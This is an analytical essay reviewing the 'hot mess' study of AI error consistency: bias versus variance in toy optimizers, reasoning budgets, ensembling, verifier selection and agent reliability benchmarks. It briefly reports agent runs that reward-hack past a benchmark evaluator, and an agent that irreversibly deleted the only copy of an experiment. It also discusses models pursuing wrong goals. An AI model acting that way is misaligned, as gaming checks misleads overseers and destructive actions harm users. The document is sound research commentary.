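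The condition number of A is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the shallowest. If it is 1, the bowl is round and the steepest way down always points at the minimum. *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022) explains that an optimizer with the right step length then reaches the minimum in one step. The researchers generated a random matrix with a condition number of 50, which turns the bowl into a long, narrow valley. Suppose the curvature is 50 across the valley and 1 along it, and the current position is one unit from the minimum in both directions. The steepest way down then leads almost straight to the valley floor, about 44 degrees away from the direction of the minimum.

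The researchers wrote an optimizer by hand to serve as the teacher. It always takes the steepest way down, in steps of fixed length:

step = −0.005 × A(x − b) / |A(x − b)|

They ran it for 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points around the minimum, and set aside a tenth of these paths to check predictions. The runs produced about 80 million pairs of a position and the step the teacher took from it. A model's input is only the position, so all the pairs must come from the same function; otherwise the input would not determine which minimum to head for. The "objective" the model has to learn is therefore a single fixed minimum and the shape of the valley around it.

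### Writing positions as digits

The models write each step one token at a time, as a language model writes text. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, found that models trained in this way can predict numbers about as well as conventional methods do. The study's version puts each number into scientific notation and keeps only the sign, the size of the negative exponent and the digits. Hägele and colleagues illustrate it with two coordinates and two digits after the decimal point:

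| Number | Scientific notation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (position) | 5.00 × 10⁻¹ | +1500 |
| −1.5 (position) | −1.50 × 10⁰ | −0150 |
| −0.012 (step) | −1.20 × 10⁻² | −2120 |
| 0.0023 (step) | 2.30 × 10⁻³ | +3230 |

The pair becomes +1500−0150−2120+3230. The paper prints −01000 for the second number, which appears to be an error, since under its rule every number in the example takes five tokens. The real data had four coordinates and four digits after the decimal point, so each pair took 56 tokens and the whole dataset took about 4.5 billion.

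Like language models, the small models learned by minimizing cross-entropy. Song and Bahri acknowledge that this loss doesn't account for numerical distance. If the right number is −0.0120, a mistake in the last digit might change it to −0.0121, while a mistake in the sign would send the model in the opposite direction, but both mistakes can produce the same loss. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, got better numerical predictions by using reinforcement learning to reward the complete number. In the toy experiment, a model with a lower prediction loss will not necessarily end up closer to the minimum, so the researchers had to test that separately.

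### Letting the models find their own way

The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Their training data contained only positions on the teacher's paths. In the test, each model predicted a step from a random starting point, the software added that step to the position, and the model predicted the next step from there. This continued for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The model had no memory of its earlier steps, and a mistake could lead it to positions unlike any in its training data.

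The study measures error with the function itself. Write m for the average final position. Then:

error = average of (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

bias² = (m − b)ᵀ A (m − b)

variance = average of (x − m)ᵀ A (x − m)

The error is twice the average final value of f, so being off by a given distance across the valley adds much more to the error than being off by the same distance along it.

Prediction loss fell with model size along a clear power law. Bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up most of the larger models' error. Error-incoherence also rose along the path for models of every size, but it levelled off lower in the small ones. Hägele and colleagues explain that small models reach a point where they can no longer follow the correct path, after which they stall and their variance drops. In one example where every model started from the same point, the larger ones kept to the teacher's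 path for longer and matched it almost perfectly at the end. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

### A different kind of variance

In the language-model tests, variance comes from running the same task repeatedly. Here, the researchers had the models choose the most likely token every time, so a model that starts twice from the same point takes exactly the same path, and averaging repeated runs would change nothing. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. It shows whether a model ends up in the same place wherever it begins, which is sensible to measure in an optimizer but differs from what the rest of the study measures.

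With this kind of variance, even a perfect optimizer can have a very high error-incoherence. The example below, which is not in the paper, applies the teacher's rule in one dimension to runs that start evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5 units from the minimum, all on the same side. The curvature is 1, but any other value would give the same ratio.

| Steps taken | Where the runs are | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
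|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 units away | 1 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0 to 1 unit away | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 200 | Half have arrived, the rest are up to 0.5 units away | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.63 |
| 300 | All are within one step of the minimum | about 0 | 0.000008 | about 1 |

Some error remains in the last row because the teacher's steps are always 0.005 long, which keeps it stepping back and forth over the minimum. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports that in one dimension, such an optimizer can settle into any of a continuous range of cycles between two points one step apart. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that in several dimensions, it ends up moving back and forth along the steepest direction. Different runs are at different points in their cycles when the test ends, so their average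 is very close to the minimum and nearly all the remaining error is variance.

The teacher's error-incoherence in this example rises from 0.08 to almost 1, even though the teacher works exactly as the researchers designed it to. A model that copied it perfectly would show the same rise. This suggests a less worrying explanation for both of the study's results. Error-incoherence may rise along the path because the runs that started closer arrive first, and it may rise with model size because larger models copy the teacher better. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar link between accuracy and a high ratio on multiple-choice tests.

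How much this explains depends on how the models' variance compares with the teacher's. If the 5-million-parameter model's final positions were much more scattered than the teacher's would be, the extra scatter is real unreliability and the researchers' interpretation holds up. Anyone with the published code could check this by running the teacher for 2,048 steps from the same 4,096 starting points.

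The location of those points is also worth checking. The paper says only that the training paths began at random points around the minimum and that the test used various starting positions. If the test points had surrounded the minimum evenly, their average would have been at the minimum, so even a model that never moved would have had almost no bias. Error-incoherence would then have been close to 1 before the first step, with little room to rise. The starting points were therefore probably off-centre, unless the researchers calculated bias in a way the paper doesn't describe.

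### Inability or a wrong aim

RobertM had this experiment in mind when he distinguished consistent errors caused by inability from those caused by inclination. He thought the experiment offered "approximately no evidence" about superintelligent AI. A model with 47,000 parameters that stalls in the wrong place does so because it can't predict the next step well enough, not because it is inclined to go there. The study's introduction, however, links bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

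Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing. He wrote that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability could cause, and asked whether RobertM really meant intention. His answer is reasonable if the goal is only to describe outcomes, but the cause matters for predicting how a model's behavior will change. Bias from inability should shrink as a model improves, whereas a model with a wrong aim may get better at achieving it.

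A model can stall without pursuing any goal. Its only input is its current position and it always outputs the most likely tokens, so if it returns to exactly the same position, it will loop until the test ends. If runs from many starting points get caught in loops close together, they will show high bias and low variance. Their final positions alone would look the same as those of a good optimizer aimed at the wrong minimum.

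An optimizer with the wrong minimum would move toward it from the start, while a weak imitator would follow the teacher for a while and then get stuck. The paper describes a tipping point, which fits the weak imitator, so RobertM seems to be right about what caused the small models' bias.

David Johnston, the commenter who had challenged RobertM's summary of the results, thought this criticism missed the purpose of the experiment. He saw it as a test of an idea he associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. On this view, an AI will become good at achieving a wide range of things, while its training only loosely determines which goals it pursues. Its failures should then be consistent, because it competently pursues the wrong goal. If bias instead falls faster than variance, that is some evidence that models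 learn the right target first. Johnston was not sure that the experiment was a great test of this, and he saw the strength of the evidence as the open question. RobertM replied that he expected both bias and variance to shrink as models improve and had no confident belief about which would shrink faster.

Johnston is right that the order of learning could be evidence even if no small model has a wrong aim. But this experiment makes the right target unusually easy to learn. The teacher always descended the same function that the researchers later used to score the models, so the training target was correct by construction, and the teacher's steps made clear where the minimum was.

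In real training, the rewards can fit more than one goal. Johnston himself mentioned an agent that learned to move right in a platform game instead of going after a coin. During training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both goals had earned the same reward. The toy experiment could not produce this kind of failure.

The target was also very simple, since four numbers specify the minimum, while the correct step changes with every position in the valley. Models would plausibly get those four numbers roughly right before they could follow a path precisely. The order might be different for an AI whose intended goal is harder to specify than the skills it needs, which may well be true of an AI meant to act on human values.

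Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers choose the training objective badly, bias will come to dominate the error as models become more capable. They could have tested this by making the teacher move toward a point some distance from b. The invented figures below assume that the misplaced target adds 0.5 to bias² at every model size and leaves the variance unchanged.

| Parameters | Variance | Bias², correct target | Error-incoherence, correct target | Bias², misplaced target | Error-incoherence, misplaced target |
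|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 500,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 5 million | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 50 million | 0.0625 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.501 | 0.11 |

The models learn equally well in both cases. As they grow, their errors become less consistent if the target is correct but eventually become more consistent if it is misplaced. In this example, the later shift would be hard to predict from the trend over the first two sizes.

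### Extrapolating from a toy

Sohl-Dickstein also defended extrapolating from small systems. He argued that current progress in AI rests on the discovery of scaling laws for loss, which often hold from toy systems up to intelligent models. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

His preference for measurement seems reasonable, and scaling laws have been useful for predicting larger models' performance. But this extrapolation is more ambitious than most. The largest Qwen3 model in the study has about 6,400 times as many parameters as the largest toy model, and its tasks have little in common with descending a quadratic function. Error-incoherence also depends on the difference between two slopes, which is harder to estimate than either slope alone. If the slope for bias is 0.5 and the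 slope for variance is 0.4, and each could be wrong by 0.1, it isn't clear that bias falls faster than variance.

The study's own results for language models are another reason for caution, since only the hardest questions showed anything like the trend in the toy experiment. Whether bias or variance falls faster evidently depends on the task, and it's hard to say whether following a smooth valley in four dimensions should count as easy or hard.

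Three changes could make the experiment more informative. The researchers could let the models sample their tokens at random, which would produce the same kind of variance as in the language-model tests. They could also train each model on many functions and include the target in its input, to see whether it can pursue a minimum it has never seen before. Finally, they could increase the number of dimensions. The blog post presents the experiment as a direct probe of their theoretical claim that optimizers are hard to train. They say this difficulty often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but they only report results for four dimensions.

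## Reasoning budgets and averaging over several attempts

Besides measuring how consistent the models' errors were, Hägele and colleagues tested two ways of changing that consistency on GPQA. They allowed the models more reasoning, and they averaged several answers into one. More reasoning made errors slightly more consistent in most of the models, while averaging had a much larger effect.

### Larger reasoning budgets

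The researchers set reasoning budgets only for the three commercial models, running o3-mini and o4-mini at three budgets each and Sonnet 4 at five. Accuracy rose with the budget. Error-incoherence fell slightly for o3-mini and o4-mini, both made by OpenAI, but not for Sonnet 4.

Even a slight fall in the Brier ratio is interesting because, when each question has one tempting wrong answer, greater accuracy on every question raises the ratio. For it to fall, the extra reasoning has to help mainly on questions the model answers inconsistently, not on those it always misses. Suppose a model answers ten questions with single letters. It always misses two, misses four on half its runs, and always gets the other four right. Its accuracy is 60% and its ratio is 0.25. If a larger budget cuts its error rate on the four uncertain questions from 50% to 10%, its accuracy rises to 76% and its ratio falls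 to 0.15. This example is only a rough guide to the study's main results, which use stated probabilities.

These results are compatible with the finding that a model's longer runs on a question are much less consistent than its shorter ones. The user sets the budget before a run begins, and a larger budget allows more reasoning on every run, including those that go smoothly. At a fixed budget, a run's length depends partly on how the run is going. Similarly, a student will usually do better on an exam with three hours than with two, but the exams on which the student is still writing at the end may be the ones that went badly.

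Consistency differed far more between longer and shorter runs at a fixed budget than between budgets. With OpenAI's models, a user who lowered the budget to avoid long, erratic runs would probably get less accurate answers that were no more consistent.

### Counting the word "Wait"

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how their reasoning budgets work, so Hägele and colleagues could only guess why larger budgets help. They think the models probably get better at backtracking and correcting their own mistakes. To look for evidence, they used Qwen3, whose reasoning anyone can read. They divided the number of times the word "Wait" appeared in the reasoning by its length, then compared the result with error-incoherence.

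The results were inconclusive. On GPQA, the relationship varied between models and was close to zero. On MMLU, errors were less consistent on questions where "Wait" was more frequent, the opposite of what we would expect if self-correction worked. Hägele and colleagues say this might reflect overcautious self-review. They also cite research in which removing failed lines of reasoning improved accuracy, and conclude that models' natural self-correction is currently very ineffective. This conclusion fits poorly with their explanation for the effect of reasoning budgets.

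Counting how often a model writes "Wait" is a weak test in any case. Models may write it more often on questions they find hard, and the word signals doubt without showing whether the doubt was justified. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which uses unnecessary tokens but does no harm, from harmful overthinking, which makes answers worse. It notes that models often continue after reaching a correct solution and may replace it with a wrong one. A better test would track interim answers at different reasoning budgets and compare how many wrong answers the model corrects with how many correct answers it changes to wrong ones.

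### Averaging several answers

Ghosal and colleagues had used the word "Wait" to force models to keep reasoning. They recommend instead dividing the token budget among several independent runs and taking a majority vote, which gave consistent gains. Hägele and colleagues studied a related method, ensembling, averaging the probabilities from several runs instead of counting votes.

The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. For each ensemble size, they formed ten non-overlapping ensembles and calculated bias and variance by comparing the ten averages. Each ensemble could therefore contain at most 32 answers.

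The effect of averaging follows from the Brier formulas. Take one answer option, and write f₁ to f_E for the probabilities that E independent runs assign to it. Write m for the average over all possible runs and V for the variance of a single run. The ensemble's probability is:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_E) / E

Over many ensembles, the average of F is still m. Bias depends only on the distance between m and the correct value, so it stays the same. The ensemble's departure from m is:

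F − m = [(f₁ − m) + (f₂ − m) + … + (f_E − m)] / E

Squaring this gives E squared terms, each of which averages V, and cross terms that multiply one run's departure by another's. Because the runs are independent, the cross terms average zero. This leaves:

variance of F = (E × V) / E² = V / E

The same holds when the formulas add up all the options. If B is the bias² of a single run and V now covers all the options:

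error-incoherence = (V/E) / (B + V/E) = V / (V + E × B)

The table applies this to the earlier example of a model that gives the correct answer, A, on 60% of runs, B on 20%, and C and D on 10% each.

| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.145 | 0.365 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.073 | 0.293 | 0.25 |
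| 32 | 0.22 | 0.018 | 0.238 | 0.08 |

As the theory predicts, o4-mini's variance fell in proportion to 1/E, its bias did not change, and its error-incoherence dropped. Any model with independent runs would show this pattern, so the experiment is more a check of the arithmetic than evidence about o4-mini in particular.

In the KL version, however, bias fell slightly as the ensembles grew. Hägele and colleagues attribute this to the small number they add to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. But KL bias would change even without that adjustment, because it depends on the geometric mean, which ordinary averaging does not preserve. In the earlier example of two runs that give the correct option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the KL bias was 1.46. If half of all runs gave 0.9 and half gave 0.01, every very large ensemble would average about 0.455, and the KL bias would be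 only 0.79.

Ensembling cannot correct an error that a model makes the same way every time. If the model always answers C, the average of 32 runs is still C. As ensembles grow, these consistent errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The study's forecast of inconsistent failures therefore applies best to AI systems that get only one attempt.

Unlike an average, a majority vote can change the bias. If a model picks the right answer on 60% of runs and the same wrong answer on the rest, a vote among five runs is right 68% of the time, and a very large vote is almost always right. If it picks the right answer on only 40% of runs, the vote among five is right 32% of the time, and a very large vote is almost always wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example using 128 mathematics problems and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A single run was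 right 27% of the time on average. Majority voting levelled off at about 43%, although the model solved 98% of the problems at least once in up to 10,000 attempts.

### Choosing among complete runs

Averaging and voting work when the answer is a letter or a list of probabilities. Two programs that fix the same bug in different ways have no useful average, and voting helps little when no two attempts are identical. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended goals lack a well-defined average, which also makes bias and variance hard to measure. For such work, developers can run an agent several times and have a checker, usually another AI model, choose the best attempt.

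*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that operate a desktop computer. One model compared screenshots from before and after each action to summarize what the agent had changed, and another compared the summaries and picked a run. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model score pairs of runs from 1 to 20. It averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which almost eliminated ties. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a small checker called Scout on runs in which people had labeled each step as correct or incorrect.

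| Study | Tasks | Runs per task | Success of a single run | Success of the chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | OSWorld (desktop computer use) | 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Kwok and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal-Bench | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
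| Rahman and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | BixBench (biological data analysis) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gains are mostly modest. Scout's training data included runs from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench but not BixBench, so the gain of about 3 percentage points on BixBench is probably the best guide to how it would do on unfamiliar work. The SWE-bench runs that Kwok and colleagues used came from three different models, so choosing among them exploits differences between models as well as differences between attempts by the same model.

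With the same runs that Kwok and colleagues used, a perfect checker would have scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench and 84.4% on SWE-bench. Their checker achieved a little over a third of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and a quarter on SWE-bench. A perfect checker would fail only on tasks where every run failed. Iyengar found 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of 175 systems had solved.

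Iyengar also derives a formula for what an imperfect checker can achieve. Suppose the checker accepts or rejects each run, and the system submits one of the accepted runs at random. Write a for the probability that a run is both correct and accepted, s for the probability that it is accepted at all, and N for the number of runs. For a single task:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

However many runs the agent makes, success cannot exceed a/s, the share of accepted runs that are correct. Suppose half of an agent's runs are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct runs and 30% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.45 and s is 0.6, so the ceiling is 75%. Four runs already give 73%, although the chance that at least one is correct is 94%. With a single run, success is 45%, compared with 50% without a checker, because the checker rejects some correct work and there is no other attempt to use instead.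 A checker also lowered single-run success for real coding agents in Iyengar's data, from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Checkers also make both consistent and inconsistent errors. When Kwok and colleagues averaged 16 evaluations instead of using one, their checker's accuracy at telling a successful run from a failed one rose from 74.7% to 77.5%. They point out that averaging reduces the checker's variance but not its bias. Using different checkers may not remove the bias either. In Iyengar's data on another set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

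If a checker has a consistent weakness and some runs cheat, choosing the run that looks most successful may favor reward hacking over honest failure. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a checker that gathers evidence about each run instead of just scoring it. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, it chose runs more accurately than the best earlier method and identified reward-hacking solutions that the benchmark's own evaluator had wrongly accepted.

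None of these studies measured error-incoherence. But choosing among runs mainly removes failures that another attempt would have avoided, so the remaining failures should be more consistent. They would remain either because all the runs share them or because the checker keeps making the same mistake.

### Actions that cannot be undone

All these methods need several attempts from the same starting point. Hägele and colleagues warn that ensembling may be impractical for agents in the real world, where actions are often irreversible. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by giving each run its own copy of a computer. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this but note that runs can still interfere with one another through shared services such as email, cloud storage or a shopping cart.

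If the runs do affect the outside world, repeating them can increase the risk of harm. An agent that does something destructive on 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of doing so at least once in five. Choosing the best run afterwards does not undo what the others did, and even the chosen run may have caused harm. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the 2,518 runs they studied. Three-quarters of these actions were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as successes. In one such run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment.

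Another approach is to compare proposed actions before the agent carries one out. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a checker scores the coding agent's first proposed action. If the score is too low, the agent proposes alternatives and the system uses the highest-scoring one. This could prevent some irreversible mistakes, provided the checker recognizes them in advance. However, choosing one action at a time gives an agent less chance to recover from a bad plan. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues prefer to compare complete runs because an agent that compares only its next actions keeps to its current plan and may miss an easier one.

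## Other measurements of consistency in AI models

In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI agents repeat their successes and failures, many using newer models than the hot mess study did. The groups define "consistent" differently, so some of their results only appear to conflict.

### Reliability and accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times, with sampling randomness set to zero where the model allowed it.

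They measured whether repeated attempts end the same way. Write p for the share of runs on which an agent completes a task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. According to the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first preprint used a faulty formula that gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. Older figures are therefore not comparable with newer ones.

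The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Outcome consistency therefore depends on how much variance there is, whereas error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. The published scores are enough to calculate the second from the first:

error-incoherence = (1 − outcome consistency) / (4 × failure rate)

The table applies this to the τ-bench scores on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page and Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

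| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 is slightly more consistent by the Princeton measure but less consistent by the hot mess measure. Haiku's outcome consistency is high largely because there are tasks it fails every time. With only five runs, both calculated ratios are about a fifth too low.

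The same calculation for all 15 agents, using their average scores on the two sets of tasks, gives ratios from 0.06 to 0.25. The three agents that succeed less than 30% of the time have the lowest ratios, at most 0.11, and the seven that succeed more than 60% of the time have ratios from 0.15 to 0.25. So the more accurate agents tend to have less consistent errors, but even they mostly fail on tasks they would probably fail again. The zero-randomness setting may have lowered these ratios for the models that allowed it.

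Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score also covers how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how well it handles faults and reworded instructions. Across the 15 agents, success rates range from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The comparison depends partly on how the researchers built the scores, because a score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise than one that starts at 17%.

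They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models could also score well on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks.

Coding agents' scores vary noticeably between runs, even without deliberate randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs from three models on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points at a temperature of zero. If results on the 500 tasks are independent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average variance of about 0.11 per task, nearly half the variance of a fair coin flip.

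### How errors build up over long tasks

An agent that rarely slips on any one step can still be unlikely to finish a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which every step succeeds with probability p, slips are independent and any slip ruins the task. The number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s is then:

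H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H at which a model has an even chance of success is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 693 if each is 99.9% reliable, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible task ten times as long. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles H, so each further doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy. The researchers relate this to a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. For a 90% chance of success, H is only about 10 steps at 99% reliability.

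To test how well models carry out a plan they already have, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the prompt named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Without reasoning, Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined during the run, contrary to the simple model in which it stays constant.

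The researchers then tested whether earlier errors caused later ones. They replaced the model's previous answers with a mix of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model became. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after a long history of correct answers, but wrong answers still reduced their accuracy.

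Qwen3's reasoning models did not have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong, so the effect probably doesn't explain the hot mess results, which mostly come from reasoning models. It can't be ruled out, though, because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the experiment therefore doesn't show how a model responds to its own mistake within one chain of thought. *Capable but Unreliable* finds something similar in agents, which tend to drift gradually from the usual route to a solution rather than fail because of a single early mistake.

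When Sinha and colleagues put all the additions into one turn, GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In preliminary tests, majority voting only slightly increased the length models could handle. If the errors were independent slips, voting should have helped more, because wrong totals would usually differ while correct ones would agree. Perhaps the models' ability drops sharply beyond a certain length.

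Results on practical tasks are more mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models and concludes that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33.0%. But the averages for all ten models suggest the opposite. They succeeded on 76.3% of short tasks, which would predict roughly 34% on tasks four times as long, but their success rate was 50.5% on those and 52.1% on the longest tasks.

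*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success rates fell as tasks got longer for all nine models it tested, except on tasks that were trivial for them. According to the paper, a good result at 8 steps is almost no guide to performance at 32. If each step independently has a 98% chance of success, for example, the overall success rate is 85% at 8 steps and 52% at 32.

Current agents often take the right steps on a long task but still fail to complete it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in realistic business software, and the average run took 68 steps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 64% of the time at its best reasoning setting. Across all the models, agents made every repair in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 41% of those runs still failed. Some agents stopped before the system had recovered, and others made a further change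 that spoiled the repair.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also be misleading on long tasks. On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so in the simple model with 98% reliable steps it falls from 0.85 at 8 steps to 0.52 at 32 and 0.08 at 128. Nearly all the error on the longest task counts as bias, although every failure comes from a random slip. Hägele and colleagues scored individual unit tests in their coding experiment, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

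### Tasks that agents never solve

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested recent frontier models on 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim for a simulated customer. Each model attempted each task 20 times. A run passed only if it left the company's records in exactly the right state, and a few tasks also had requirements for the final reply.

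Their published counts show how many failures occurred on tasks the model never solved. The counts also set an upper limit on error-incoherence, because variance is greatest if all the tasks a model sometimes solves have the same success rate. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Success rate | Always solved | Never solved | Failures on never-solved tasks | Highest possible error-incoherence |
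|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 62% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 26% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 | 35% | 0.42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 14% | 0.47 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate, but Opus 5 fails mostly on tasks it never solves, while GPT-5.4 fails mostly on tasks it sometimes solves. GPT-6 Astra has a lower overall success rate than GPT-5.4, but there are far more tasks that it solves on every attempt.

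Random slips can't easily explain Astra's results. The tasks required between 1 and 19 actions, and no single slip rate would make Astra succeed every time on 231 of them and never on another 147. Most of those 147 tasks were solvable. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed all 20 attempts on only 31 tasks, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never did.

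The share of failures on never-solved tasks was already 64% for Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded only 32% of the time, so this change doesn't simply come with newer models. Some of GPT-5.4's variation may also come from the simulated customer, which was a language model. An automated check flagged unsupported statements in 10.4% of the customer's replies to GPT-5.4 but only 1.7% of its replies to Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of such flags.

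Making tasks harder can also add mainly consistent failures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary tasks with versions that contain added hazards. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. Thirteen models attempted each task four times, and each model lost more tasks by failing all four attempts than by failing only some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the ordinary tasks on a single attempt, but it solved only 44% of the versions with hazards in at least one of four attempts.

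Repeated failure is common in coding too. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For almost every task, a model's runs either all succeeded or all failed. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run but solved 44% of the tasks on average, and 68% of its failures came from 19 tasks that it failed all five times. That limits its error-incoherence to about 0.23. All four models failed every run on the same eight tasks. Faulty tests like those in OpenAI's audit could explain some of these failures.

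Mehta argues that the agents misread a task in the same way each time, because their wrong fixes for it resembled one another much more than fixes for different tasks did. This comparison is weak, since any two attempts at the same bug will tend to change the same part of the code. It would be more informative to compare the agents' wrong fixes with other models' wrong fixes for the same bug.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that repeated failures are only partly alike. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares pairs of agent runs on customer-service tasks. On one of its similarity scores, pairs of successful runs averaged 0.95 and pairs of failed runs averaged 0.40. A pass-or-fail test would count all of those failures as the same, so some of the bias measured with such tests is probably variation between failures that the tests don't capture.

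Differences between runs don't always matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. The success rate was 90.2% where the sequence of tools was stable and 61.2% where it wasn't, while variation in the details had no clear effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs by four models, stable behavior was also associated with correct answers overall. But on the hardest questions, 52 of the 61 cases of stable behavior were wrong, partly because the paper defines hard questions as those the models usually get wrong.

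An agent can also act the same way each time it attempts one task but differently on another. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures whether an agent follows a similar strategy across different tasks, and reports that frontier systems stay highly consistent from easy tasks to hard ones. Consistency across tasks is closer to a stable character, but it isn't evidence of a stable goal, since an agent could use the same strategy to pursue different goals.

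### Steadier preferences and shared mistakes

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function. The fit improves as models become more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the emergence of value systems. This result conflicts more directly with Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis than with the 2026 measurements, because his survey asked raters how well a single utility function could explain an entity's behavior.

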